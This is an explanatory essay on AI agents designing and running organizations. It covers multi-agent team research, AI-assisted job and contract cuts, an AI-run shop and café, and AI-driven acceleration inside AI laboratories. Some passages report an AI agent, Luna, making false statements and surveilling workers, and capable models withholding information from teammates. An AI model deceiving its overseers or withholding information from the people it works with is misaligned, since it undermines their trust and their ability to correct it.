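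Across three models and three tests, the hierarchy beat the flat team in seven of nine comparisons. It also used 46% to 79% fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. But it used 4 to 22 times as many tokens as the single agent, which may explain part of its advantage over that agent.

The hierarchy was also better at declining to answer unanswerable questions. In its standard setting, it declined 19% to 37% of those in SQuAD, while the flat team declined at most 3%. The single agent declined none with any of the three models, which may mean that its instructions did not make clear that it could decline.

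Yu and colleagues give the AI more freedom. In their system, OneManCompany, the only human is a "CEO" who writes a short brief. The work then goes as follows:

1. An AI human-resources manager searches an online market of ready-made agents and draws up a shortlist. The human approves the hires.
2. An AI operations chief divides the project into tasks, works out which depend on which, and assigns them.
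3. A supervising agent accepts or rejects each result before any dependent task can start.
4. After a rejection, the supervisor can divide the work differently, reassign it or recruit someone new. After three rounds of review, the problem goes to a higher supervisor.
5. When the project ends, the agents' reports become written procedures for later projects. The human-resources agent reviews everyone's work every three projects. An agent that fails three reviews in a row gets one more chance before the system removes it.

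In one project, the team built a fighting game, and a human tester noticed that the characters' movements didn't display correctly. The art agent had put many frames of animation on one sheet. The AI managers gave the agent a new skill for cutting up such sheets and sent the work through again.

OneManCompany scored 84.67% on 50 software projects, 15.48 percentage points above the best earlier result. The comparison is unfair to the earlier systems because OneManCompany used a newer Claude model than any of them. It also hired its engineer, architect and code reviewer at the start of the first project, so the score is weak evidence about reorganizing during the work. Yu and colleagues have not separately measured whether performance reviews and the removal of agents help.

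*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) used more than 20,000 runs to test how much freedom agents should have. The best arrangement put agents in a fixed order. Each saw the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or declined to take part. With 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, this arrangement scored 0.875 for quality, compared with 0.767 when a coordinator assigned the roles. In a smaller test with a weaker model, it scored 44% higher than letting all the agents choose at once, which led several to choose the same role.

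With the fixed order, however, agents both choose their roles and see finished work that the coordinator's team doesn't have. Seeing that work may matter more than choosing roles. In a separate comparison of free and fixed roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher with free roles (0.594 against 0.574), while the weaker GLM-5 scored lower (0.519 against 0.574). Another AI model gave all these scores.

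### Automated search for designs

A program can also search for a good team before the real work begins. It proposes a design, runs it on practice tasks, scores the results, changes the design and tries again. *Multi-Agent System Search via Active Substructure-aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes several such methods. AFlow, for example, writes the workflow as code and searches through possible edits, while EvoMAS evolves the agents' roles and instructions. Early methods produced one team for a whole type of task, but newer ones can build a different team for each request.

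Searching for a team design involves a trade-off between flexibility and reliability. According to *OptiMAS* (2026), many methods choose roles from a fixed list, so they can't create new ones. Systems that rewrite their own code are more flexible but often produce teams that don't run.

*ABSTRAL* (Song, Yue and Pang, 2026) designs teams of agents and records its lessons in a document that people can read. After each round, it compares successful runs with failed ones and revises the document. It created specialist roles that were missing from the starting design. Lessons from one field also helped in another, where one round of search did as well as three rounds from scratch. The final team passed about 66% of its banking test tasks. Teams wasted many turns and hit the turn limit on two-thirds of tasks, but they still did better than single agents.

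A search may find a team that works well only on the practice tasks. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, tested for this with agents in simulated environments and found improvements that carried over to new tasks. They also found that luck in individual runs could mislead the search, and that making only small edits could keep it stuck near its starting point. Levinthal's model predicts the same problem for firms that change one thing at a time.

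### When more agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison of single agents and teams. It covers 260 combinations of model, structure and test, with the same tools, instructions and computing budget for single agents and four kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
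|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The average effect was close to zero (−0.3%), but the effect depends heavily on the task. Financial analysis divides well because agents can study filings and news separately. In Minecraft, an agent has to look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object, in that order. One team had one agent look up the recipe and a second check an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third agent did necessary work.

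Communication also used up the budget. Every system had about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per task. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, which left about 670 tokens for each, while a team with a coordinator took 27.7 turns and had about 170. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for a team of n agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The estimated number of turns is about 24 for three agents and 157 for ten. The figure for ten is an extrapolation, since the main tests used at most four agents.

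Checking reduced the damage from mistakes. Teams that only joined separate answers succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% for teams with a coordinator and 46.6% for single agents. The study's finding that unchecked teams amplify errors 17-fold comes from the agents' working records. In their final results, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Kim and colleagues suggest that teams rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. On the software and command-line tests, this rule correctly predicted whether teams would help or hurt in 15 of 16 cases. The office tasks are an exception, and the statistical evidence for the rule weakens after allowing for the small number of tests. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues call it a practical rule, not a universal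 principle. If it holds, better models will need teams for fewer of today's tasks, though people may give them harder ones.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason why a single agent can match a team. A message about a document can't contain more information about it than the document does, and often contains less. They found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that combine several facts when both used the same number of reasoning tokens. Their theory predicts that teams catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long text, or when the team uses more tokens. On MuSiQue, a test made up of such multi-fact questions, OrgAgent's hierarchy used at least four times as many tokens as a single agent, so its lead there might shrink if both used the same number.

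Counting tokens per agent can also make a large team look more efficient than it is, because each agent does less of the work. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the number of agents building web applications from 1 to 32. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising as the team grew. In a separate test on five applications, their coordinated team completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for the coding agent Claude Code, but took about a third longer.

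Agents can struggle to cooperate even when each is capable. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent doing both jobs. Letting the agents message each other reduced conflicts between their edits but did not raise the success rate. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warns that an edit will cause a conflict and its partner goes ahead anyway. The pairs had no coordinator and the tasks were chosen to overlap, so a better structure might have prevented some failures.

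### Departments in an AI-run biotech firm

Many agent teams copy human job titles. *Do AI-Native Biotechs Need Departments?* (Wang, 2026) asks whether a drug company run by AI should copy human departments too. Human firms have departments partly because no one person can master all of biology, regulation and sales, whereas agents can all work from one detailed record.

The benchmark has 45 past decisions, such as whether to back semaglutide as a treatment for obesity. The agents saw only public sources from before each decision, then chose to go ahead, stop, watch or find a partner. An automatic score measured how well each answer dealt with business deals, regulatory approval and revenue.

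| Structure | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Shared record, with agents for deals, approval, revenue and investment | 4.68 |
| Departments with a shared record and stronger internal challenge | 4.49 |
| Ordinary departments | 4.33 |
| Shared record of the drug's evidence and risks | 4.26 |

An AI judge that looked for commercial value preferred the top structure to ordinary departments by 42 cases to 3, but preferred it to the improved departments by only 26 to 19. When Wang asked the judge about general decision quality instead, it preferred the improved departments by 25 to 20. Either close result could easily be due to chance. The first large win is therefore due in large part to the choice of objective, since the judge rewarded the subjects that the winning structure was built to cover.

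The benchmark can't show that any structure would develop better drugs. No agent ran a trial or negotiated a deal, and the revenue score measures whether an answer covers factors such as insurers and competitors, not whether its forecast is right. OpenAI's Codex made the decisions and judged the closer comparisons. The model behind it may have learned in training how famous drugs turned out, even though its sources predate those outcomes. Wang thinks departments could remain useful for human oversight even if agents don't need them to divide the work.

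### What carries over to human organizations

Findings about the work itself are the most likely to carry over from agents to people. Handoffs take time and lose information whether people or agents make them, and dividing a job helps most when its parts are independent. Mutual Benefit gained by giving one case manager a job that 19 people had shared, much as a single agent does better at sequential tasks. But the numbers don't carry over. A hospital needs many people because each has limited hours and training, while a model knows something about both medicine and law and can work all night.

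Agents also have no careers, loyalties or legal rights. OneManCompany can remove an agent without having to negotiate, pay compensation or protect morale among the rest. These experiments therefore test whether AI can propose and adjust a structure, but they leave out most of what makes reorganizing people difficult.

AI agents don't necessarily cooperate just because they have no careers to protect. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, agents had instructions to maximize the group's revenue and could help each other without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information when they gained nothing by it. Small incentives to share helped, so an AI organization may also need something like a bonus scheme.

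Copies of one model also share blind spots. If a reviewer runs on the same model as the drafter, it may accept the drafter's mistakes, so agreement among four copies is weaker evidence than agreement among four people with different training. Mixing models doesn't always help. Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on web research than teams using only the stronger model, while mixed teams that discussed the work as equals gained 2 points. Xian and colleagues add that agents may not consistently keep to their assigned roles over a long exchange, a problem that standard theories of organization design don't cover.

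The results apply most directly to other agent teams, including those that do research inside AI laboratories. Even for these teams, task scores alone are not enough to choose a structure, because AI organizations can be less aligned with their users' goals than single agents. For a human organization, agents could test a plan before anyone changes jobs, like the simulated workers in Stanford's Virtual Design Team but with real files. An insurer might have agents process old applications under a proposed structure to see whether each one gets the facts it needs. The test would still miss any steps that the old files don't record.

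## Has AI restructured a real organization?

No AI is known to have restructured a large organization without people making the decision. But AI and simpler software have picked contracts for officials to cancel and workers for managers to dismiss, and an AI agent has set up and staffed a small shop. The table shows who handled the first four stages in each case.

| Case | Diagnosed | Proposed | Decided | Carried out | Degree of delegation |
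|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job cuts at Block, 2026 | People | People | People | People | None reported |
| US veterans' contracts, 2025 | AI | AI | Officials | Officials | AI drafts |
| US humanities grants, 2025 | AI and officials | Officials | Officials | Officials | AI advises |
| Layoffs at Xsolla, 2021 | Software | Software | Chief executive | Managers | Software drafts |
| Dismissals at an Amazon warehouse, 2017–2018 | Software | Software | Software, unless a manager overrode it | Managers | Software acts within limits |
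| Stock, prices and shifts at Andon Market, 2026 | AI | AI | AI | AI and shop staff | AI acts within limits |
| A dismissal at Andon Market, 2026 | AI, after a prompt from people | AI | People | People | AI drafts |

### Block

Companies often remove layers of management without help from AI. In a survey of about 15,000 workers for the consulting firm Korn Ferry's *Workforce 2025* report, 41% said their employer had removed layers of management. Block, which owns Cash App and Square, is the best-known company to give AI as the reason.

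On 26 February 2026, Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. Fortune (2026) noted that the cut, about 40% of the workforce, included people who worked on AI. In a statement that appears in FOX 13's *Block layoffs*, Dorsey credited AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams". According to The HR Digest, he also wrote that "we" had reviewed which roles and people the company needed, so people made this decision. There are no reports of an AI drawing up the list of jobs to cut.

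In March, Dorsey and Botha described how AI would take over managers' role of relaying information. Block's employees work remotely, so their decisions, discussions, code and plans are already recorded digitally. An AI would use these records to maintain a "company world model", a constantly updated picture of what people are building, what is holding them up, and where the company's resources are going. Employees could consult it instead of waiting for a manager to tell them.

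This would leave three roles:

- **Individual contributors** build and run one part of the system, and make decisions about that part themselves.
- **Directly responsible individuals** own a problem that crosses teams. One might spend 90 days on why a certain group of merchants is leaving, with full authority to draw on other teams.
- **Player-coaches** replace traditional managers. They help colleagues develop, but still write code or design products themselves.

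People would still handle ethical decisions, unfamiliar situations, and choices where a mistake could destroy the company. But AI would also influence what they work on. The plan includes an "intelligence layer" that combines Block's services to suit a particular customer, for example by offering a restaurant a loan before a slow season. If the AI needs a service that Block lacks, that service goes on the list of things to build. The AI could have a good deal of real authority over the company's priorities, even though people still choose the roles and reporting lines.

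Dorsey and Botha wrote that Block was in the "early stages" of this change and that parts of it would probably break before they worked. So the company cut the jobs before it had shown that the world model could do what managers did.

Block also had reasons to cut jobs that had little to do with AI. It had 13,000 employees in late 2023, when Dorsey told staff that the company had grown much faster than its business. Block then cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to The Block's *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce*. It also reorganized its reporting lines in 2024. Less than three weeks before the February announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of the remaining jobs were at risk. Fortune (2026) also reported that Dorsey later conceded that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic, partly because Square and Cash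 App had separate structures, but said that the company had corrected this in 2024. AI may have made the cut much larger, but Block would probably have cut some jobs anyway.

The company's results since then have been strong. Gross profit in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.24 billion, up 22% from a year earlier. Adjusted operating income rose 92%, from $480 million to $923 million (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*).

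Block expects the job cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200 million to $225 million a quarter. Even if the third quarter included the full savings, they would account for only about half of the $443 million increase in adjusted operating income.

Cash App's growth is another important cause. Its gross profit rose 27%, compared with 14% at Square, and it provided about three-quarters of Block's total increase. Cash App has been lending more, which brings in income but also leads to losses when customers don't repay. Block's losses on loans and other money owed to it rose 65.6% to $601.7 million. The company subtracts these losses after calculating gross profit, so the 22% figure doesn't reflect them.

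Block also expected much of this growth before it cut the jobs. In November 2025, it forecast a gross profit of $11.98 billion for 2026, and its latest forecast is only about 5% higher, at $12.63 billion. In Adams (2026), *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, Dorsey says Block now develops and ships products faster and other businesses could copy its approach. But nobody can observe how fast Block would have shipped those products with the same AI tools if it hadn't reorganized.

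In February, Dorsey had argued for a single large cut because repeated rounds damage morale and trust. But on 4 November, a day after the strong results, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* reports this from a message that Business Insider saw. The message covered customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. It described fewer roles, changed responsibilities and "shifting some reporting lines". It also mentioned better tools for routine tasks but did not name AI. Block has not disclosed how many people lost their jobs. It says the February restructuring ended in the second quarter, so this appears to be a separate one, and people announced it, as they did in February.

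*Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Block's chief financial officer, Amrita Ahuja, expects AI agents to appear on organization charts. Being on the chart would give an agent a job in the organization but no power to change its structure.

### Contracts and grants in the US government

AI had a more direct part in the US government's 2025 cuts. President Trump had set up a cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), and some of its staff used language models to decide what to cancel.

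ProPublica reported in June 2025 on a tool that a DOGE engineer, Sahil Lavingia, built for the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool gave a language model roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract and instructions about which kinds of work the department could do without. The model labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning unnecessary.

The tool made serious mistakes. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia told ProPublica that there were errors and that nobody should simply do what the code recommended. The department said that its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them. ProPublica found at least two dozen cancelled contracts that had been on the list, but couldn't tell how many of the cancellations were due to the AI.

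Nobody has published an error rate for the tool's main judgment, which was whether the department needed each contract. A model that reads only the opening pages could easily miss why a hospital needs a service. Measuring the error rate would require people who knew the work to review a random sample of both the contracts the tool flagged and those it passed. The wrong dollar values are easier to find because anyone can check them against the contract.

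In a second case, the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, museums and films, cancelled more than 1,400 grants in April 2025. Scholarly associations and authors sued in a federal court in New York, and the New York Times reported on the evidence in March 2026. DOGE staff had put short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion. They required an answer that began with yes or no and fit within 120 characters. ChatGPT's answer was yes for a grant to replace a museum's heating and ventilation system.

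The staff had chosen the test, and people cancelled the grants. The cuts covered most of the grants awarded under President Biden, so many projects might have lost their funding regardless of ChatGPT's answers. Even so, officials could cite an AI's answer as a reason for a decision without having read the application.

Neither tool designed a new structure. Cancelling a contract changes who does the work, but the veterans' tool did not produce a plan for who would take it over. A human consultant who recommended closing a department without such a plan would have done only part of the job.

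Wired reported in February 2025 that DOGE staff appeared to be editing AutoRIF, a program the Defense Department developed more than 20 years earlier to help with layoffs. By law, federal agencies must rank employees by factors such as length of service, veteran status and performance ratings, and software can apply these rules without AI. Officials still have to choose which jobs to abolish first.

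### Dismissal by algorithm

Companies used software to choose whom to dismiss well before they had AI agents. In August 2021, Xsolla, which handles payments for video games, dismissed about 150 people, mostly at its office in Perm, Russia. Its chief executive, Alexander Agapitov, wrote to them that a data team had analysed their activity in email, chats, documents and work-tracking software and labelled them unengaged and unproductive.

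Agapitov made the decision, but the software appears to have had much of the real authority because it determined who was on the list. Activity records don't capture every conversation, so an employee who prevents problems by talking to people can look idle.

Amazon delegated more to software. In 2019, The Verge obtained a letter from one of the company's lawyers about a Baltimore warehouse where Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity in roughly a year. According to the letter, a system tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system. The letter's figures don't show how often they did, so it is unclear how much control they had in practice.

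In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software detected possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that, for some of the drivers, the human part in the decision was little more than symbolic. A company can therefore say that a system only proposes decisions for people to approve, even when the system mostly acts alone.

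These systems change who holds a job but not how the organization is structured. When Amazon's software dismisses a packer, another person can take the same job under the same supervisor. There is no well-documented case of an AI redrawing the reporting lines of an established company on its own authority.

### A shop run by an AI agent

The most freedom an AI has had over a whole organization is at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with only a few employees. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna a company credit card, internet access and a budget of $100,000. It told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna chose the brand and the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned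 a mural and hired the staff.

Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires (2026) reports three hires by August, including one part-timer. Andon Labs legally employs the workers with guaranteed pay, so their wages don't depend on the shop's sales or on Luna's judgment alone.

The shop opened in April 2026, and SFist (2026) reported that Luna had scheduled no staff for opening day. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a reporter finding an odd mix of stock and far too many candles. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that Luna made false statements, monitored workers and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

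In the post *On Running a Real Business*, the agent Luna writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. In one week it approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed employees' schedules. When a checkout tool broke, it asked "the Board" (the people at Andon Labs) for help. An agent's own account is weak evidence of how independent it is, especially since Luna had made false statements before. But the account fits the shop's stock and the scheduling mistakes, which people would probably have caught if they had approved each decision.

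The founders stepped in more firmly over a dismissal in August. One worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave the worker warnings and arranged more training, but did nothing more until Andon Labs told it to search its records for the policy and assess whether the worker was still suitable. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* says that Luna first suggested a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after more guidance. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

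People prompted the decision, Luna drafted it, and people then approved it, though headlines described this as an AI firing a person. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Andon Labs says it intervenes only when the AI does something illegal or unethical. Tolerating a late employee is neither, so by intervening here the company went beyond its own rule.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would have dismissed the worker much sooner. This single case shows that an AI with no personal ties to an employee won't necessarily act faster than a person. The forgotten policy is a greater concern for redesign, because an AI that reorganizes a company can't enforce the new structure or judge whether it worked unless it keeps track of its own decisions for months.

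The staff had mixed opinions of their AI manager. One told Pirate Wires it was the easiest job he had ever had, because his boss was "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews reports that other workers found the experience "nauseating and disgusting".

The shop has also done badly as a business. In the shop's first weeks, Luna spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth of goods, according to Good Morning America. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports a loss of about $13,000 and says that, by Luna's calculation, the shop needs about $500 a day to break even. Rent alone is $7,500 a month, or $250 a day. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, and the shop still had not made one by mid-August. In Axios's *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, an employee said the shop's backers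 would cover its costs for three years, so it could stay open with sales that might have closed an ordinary shop.

Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona hires the staff and manages supplies. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Mona runs on Google's Gemini. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes Mona ordering 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Despite such mistakes, the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. But *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that customers make fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in.

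Poor sales don't prove that Luna or Mona chose a bad structure, since a shop can divide its work sensibly and still stock products that few customers want. A stronger model might also run both businesses better. But neither agent had to reorganize an existing workforce, because both started with empty premises.

Petersson expects the main disruption to come from new companies that use AI from the start, have no human staff, and undercut established firms. That would still be succession. AI could speed it up by making new firms cheaper to start and run, even if established firms remained just as hard to reorganize.

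## Would AI-led redesign make a takeoff faster?

AI could speed up an economic takeoff by reorganizing old firms or making it easier for new ones to replace them, because the economy could then benefit from AI sooner. A takeoff in AI capabilities depends mainly on a few AI laboratories, whose research could speed up even if no other organization changed. The effect of redesign on capabilities therefore depends on whether the laboratories themselves are slow to reorganize.

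### Why adoption might stay slow

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the best-known case for a slow economic takeoff. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish invention (a new AI method), innovation (a useful product based on it) and diffusion (the spread of that product through society), and argue that each has its own pace.

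In an example from a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, creating a better language model is invention, and building a legal research tool on it is innovation. Diffusion happens only when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, add a stage called adaptation after early adoption. Organizational redesign belongs mostly in that last stage.

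Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to trail technical ability by decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous, because institutions, organizations and regulators can change only so fast. A better model doesn't by itself make them change faster. A hospital that needs three years to agree on new duties for its nurses may still need three years when the software is twice as good.

In the interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu similarly expect very capable AI to be one part of a larger transition. They compare it to the Industrial Revolution, in which more horsepower was only one part of the change. Agriculture, transport, law and finance changed at about the same time, and people moved to cities.

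### Firms run entirely by AI

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues the opposite in an essay on fully automated firms. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he says people think too much about how clever a single AI will be and too little about the advantages AIs have collectively. Because AIs are digital, a firm could copy them, merge them and run as many as it can afford. Patel expects this to let firms staffed and managed by AI grow, coordinate and improve in ways human firms can't.

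Copying AI agents would remove much of the work of redesigning an organization. After Mutual Benefit found that one case manager could handle a whole application, it still had to train more case managers. A firm of AI agents could copy its first successful case manager, along with everything the agent had learned on the job. It could also test a new structure on copies of its staff while the originals kept working.

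AI-run firms could also undercut old ones instead of reforming them, as Petersson of Andon Labs expects. A new law firm run by AI would not need to persuade the partners of existing firms to change how they work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to new firms too, though less strongly. The new law firm would escape the old partners' vested interests, but it would still need clients who trust it and permission to practise. It might also lack knowledge that the old firm never wrote down. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticizes a broader habit of treating artificial general intelligence as an "alkahest", the universal solvent of alchemy, which will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. That view assumes that most of what would be lost is waste, and the old American factories that dropped useful routines after adopting AI are a reason to doubt this.

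Those who expect faster change can answer that a slow start is little evidence of what comes later. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. A sufficiently capable AI might negotiate with a regulator and design the factory that would use it, neither of which electricity could do.

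Even in *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI takes years to take over management. Corporations without human workers exist in 2032, but most are gimmicks. Automated management spreads widely over the next few years, usually under a human board. Many firms keep people for physical work until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s. The story isn't evidence about dates, but automating management before physical work is plausible because management involves less physical equipment than most of the work it directs.

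### How much of the delay could AI remove?

Much of the disagreement about adoption is about where the delay occurs, and the illustrative calculation below shows why that matters. Its figures don't come from any industry. It assumes that reorganizing around a new technology takes 30 years, and that AI cuts the time spent on diagnosis and on waiting for willing leaders to a tenth.

| Part of the delay | Without AI | With AI | With AI and no physical rebuilding |
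|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing the problem | 5 years | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Waiting for willing leaders | 12 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Obtaining consent | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rebuilding | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Learning | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **30** | **14.7** | **6.7** |

AI cuts the delay from 30 years to 14.7, which makes the change only about twice as fast. Even if diagnosis and waiting took no time, 13 years would remain, a speedup of about 2.3. For an office that doesn't need to rebuild anything, AI cuts the delay from 22 years to 6.7, a speedup of about 3.3.

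In general, if part i of the delay takes tᵢ years and AI makes it sᵢ times faster, then

speedup = (sum of all tᵢ) / (sum of all tᵢ / sᵢ)

Where AI has no effect, sᵢ is 1. However fast AI makes the other parts, the overall speedup can't exceed the total delay divided by the delay from the parts AI leaves unchanged. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a faster component can speed up a whole program.

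The result depends most on the 12 years of waiting. If the AI only advises and reluctant leaders ignore it, only diagnosis gets faster. The delay then falls to 25.5 years, a speedup of less than 1.2 times.

Some of the 12 years may have been a wait for buildings to wear out, because many factory owners put off electrification while their old buildings still worked well enough. If that wait took up six years, AI leaves 20.1 years instead of 14.7. A historian who saw the change arrive with a new chief executive could easily attribute the delay to the old leadership when the buildings were the cause.

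Other changes to the calculation would increase the speedup from AI. It adds the parts together as if each had to finish before the next began. If a firm could obtain consent and train its staff during the eight years of rebuilding, the delay would be 25 years without AI and 9.7 with it, a speedup of 2.6 times. Robots that halved the rebuilding time would reduce the original 14.7-year delay with AI to 10.7 years. Each part's share of the delay also varies by industry, since a hospital needs more consent than a software company and a steelworks needs more rebuilding than either.

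Replacing old firms takes time too. If AI-run firms start with 1% of a market, their share has to double between five and six times to reach half. That takes less than six years if it doubles every year, and about 17 if it doubles every three years, which is as long as the old firms in the example spend on diagnosis and waiting for leaders. Replacement is therefore faster only if the new firms grow quickly, and the AI-run shop in San Francisco and café in Stockholm have not yet made a profit.

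### Do AI laboratories face the same delay?

Most parts of the delay should be shorter in an AI laboratory. Its work is already digital, its leaders want to automate that work, and few outsiders have to agree before a researcher hands a task to an agent. The main exception is rebuilding, because larger training runs need more chips, buildings and electricity.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes that laboratories publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. Anthropic itself seems to have changed quickly. It estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

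IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did the tasks, and separate Claude models rated each task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but over 90% of it involved at least collaboration between people and AI.

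A company's own models may rate their work too generously, and the estimate covers tasks, not decisions about who should do them. Still, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a similar shift in the company's code, with Claude writing more than 80% of the code added in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

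Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing AI, and this shift happened without a change of chief executive. That counts against the idea that a major change in who does what must wait for a new chief executive. But in this case people reorganized around AI, and Anthropic has not reported that Claude decided the company's reporting lines or who may approve what.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI has sped up the company's research. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed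 about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check whether METR looked for organizational bottlenecks, such as slow approvals, or how serious those might become.

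One such bottleneck has already appeared at Anthropic, where people could not review code fast enough as Claude wrote more of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. An AI reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the company's code. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Moving a check from people to software is a small redesign, and it took far less time than AT&T needed to replace its operators.

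Faster work can also have drawbacks that don't appear in counts of code. One Anthropic employee described colleagues' old habit of helping each other as "a gift economy of small favors" and said that asking Claude instead meant losing chances to collaborate. People learn what their colleagues are working on through such favours, so if the favours stop, a laboratory may need another way to share that information.

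Choosing what to work on could be a more lasting bottleneck. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential in about a week. The agents shared findings and closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

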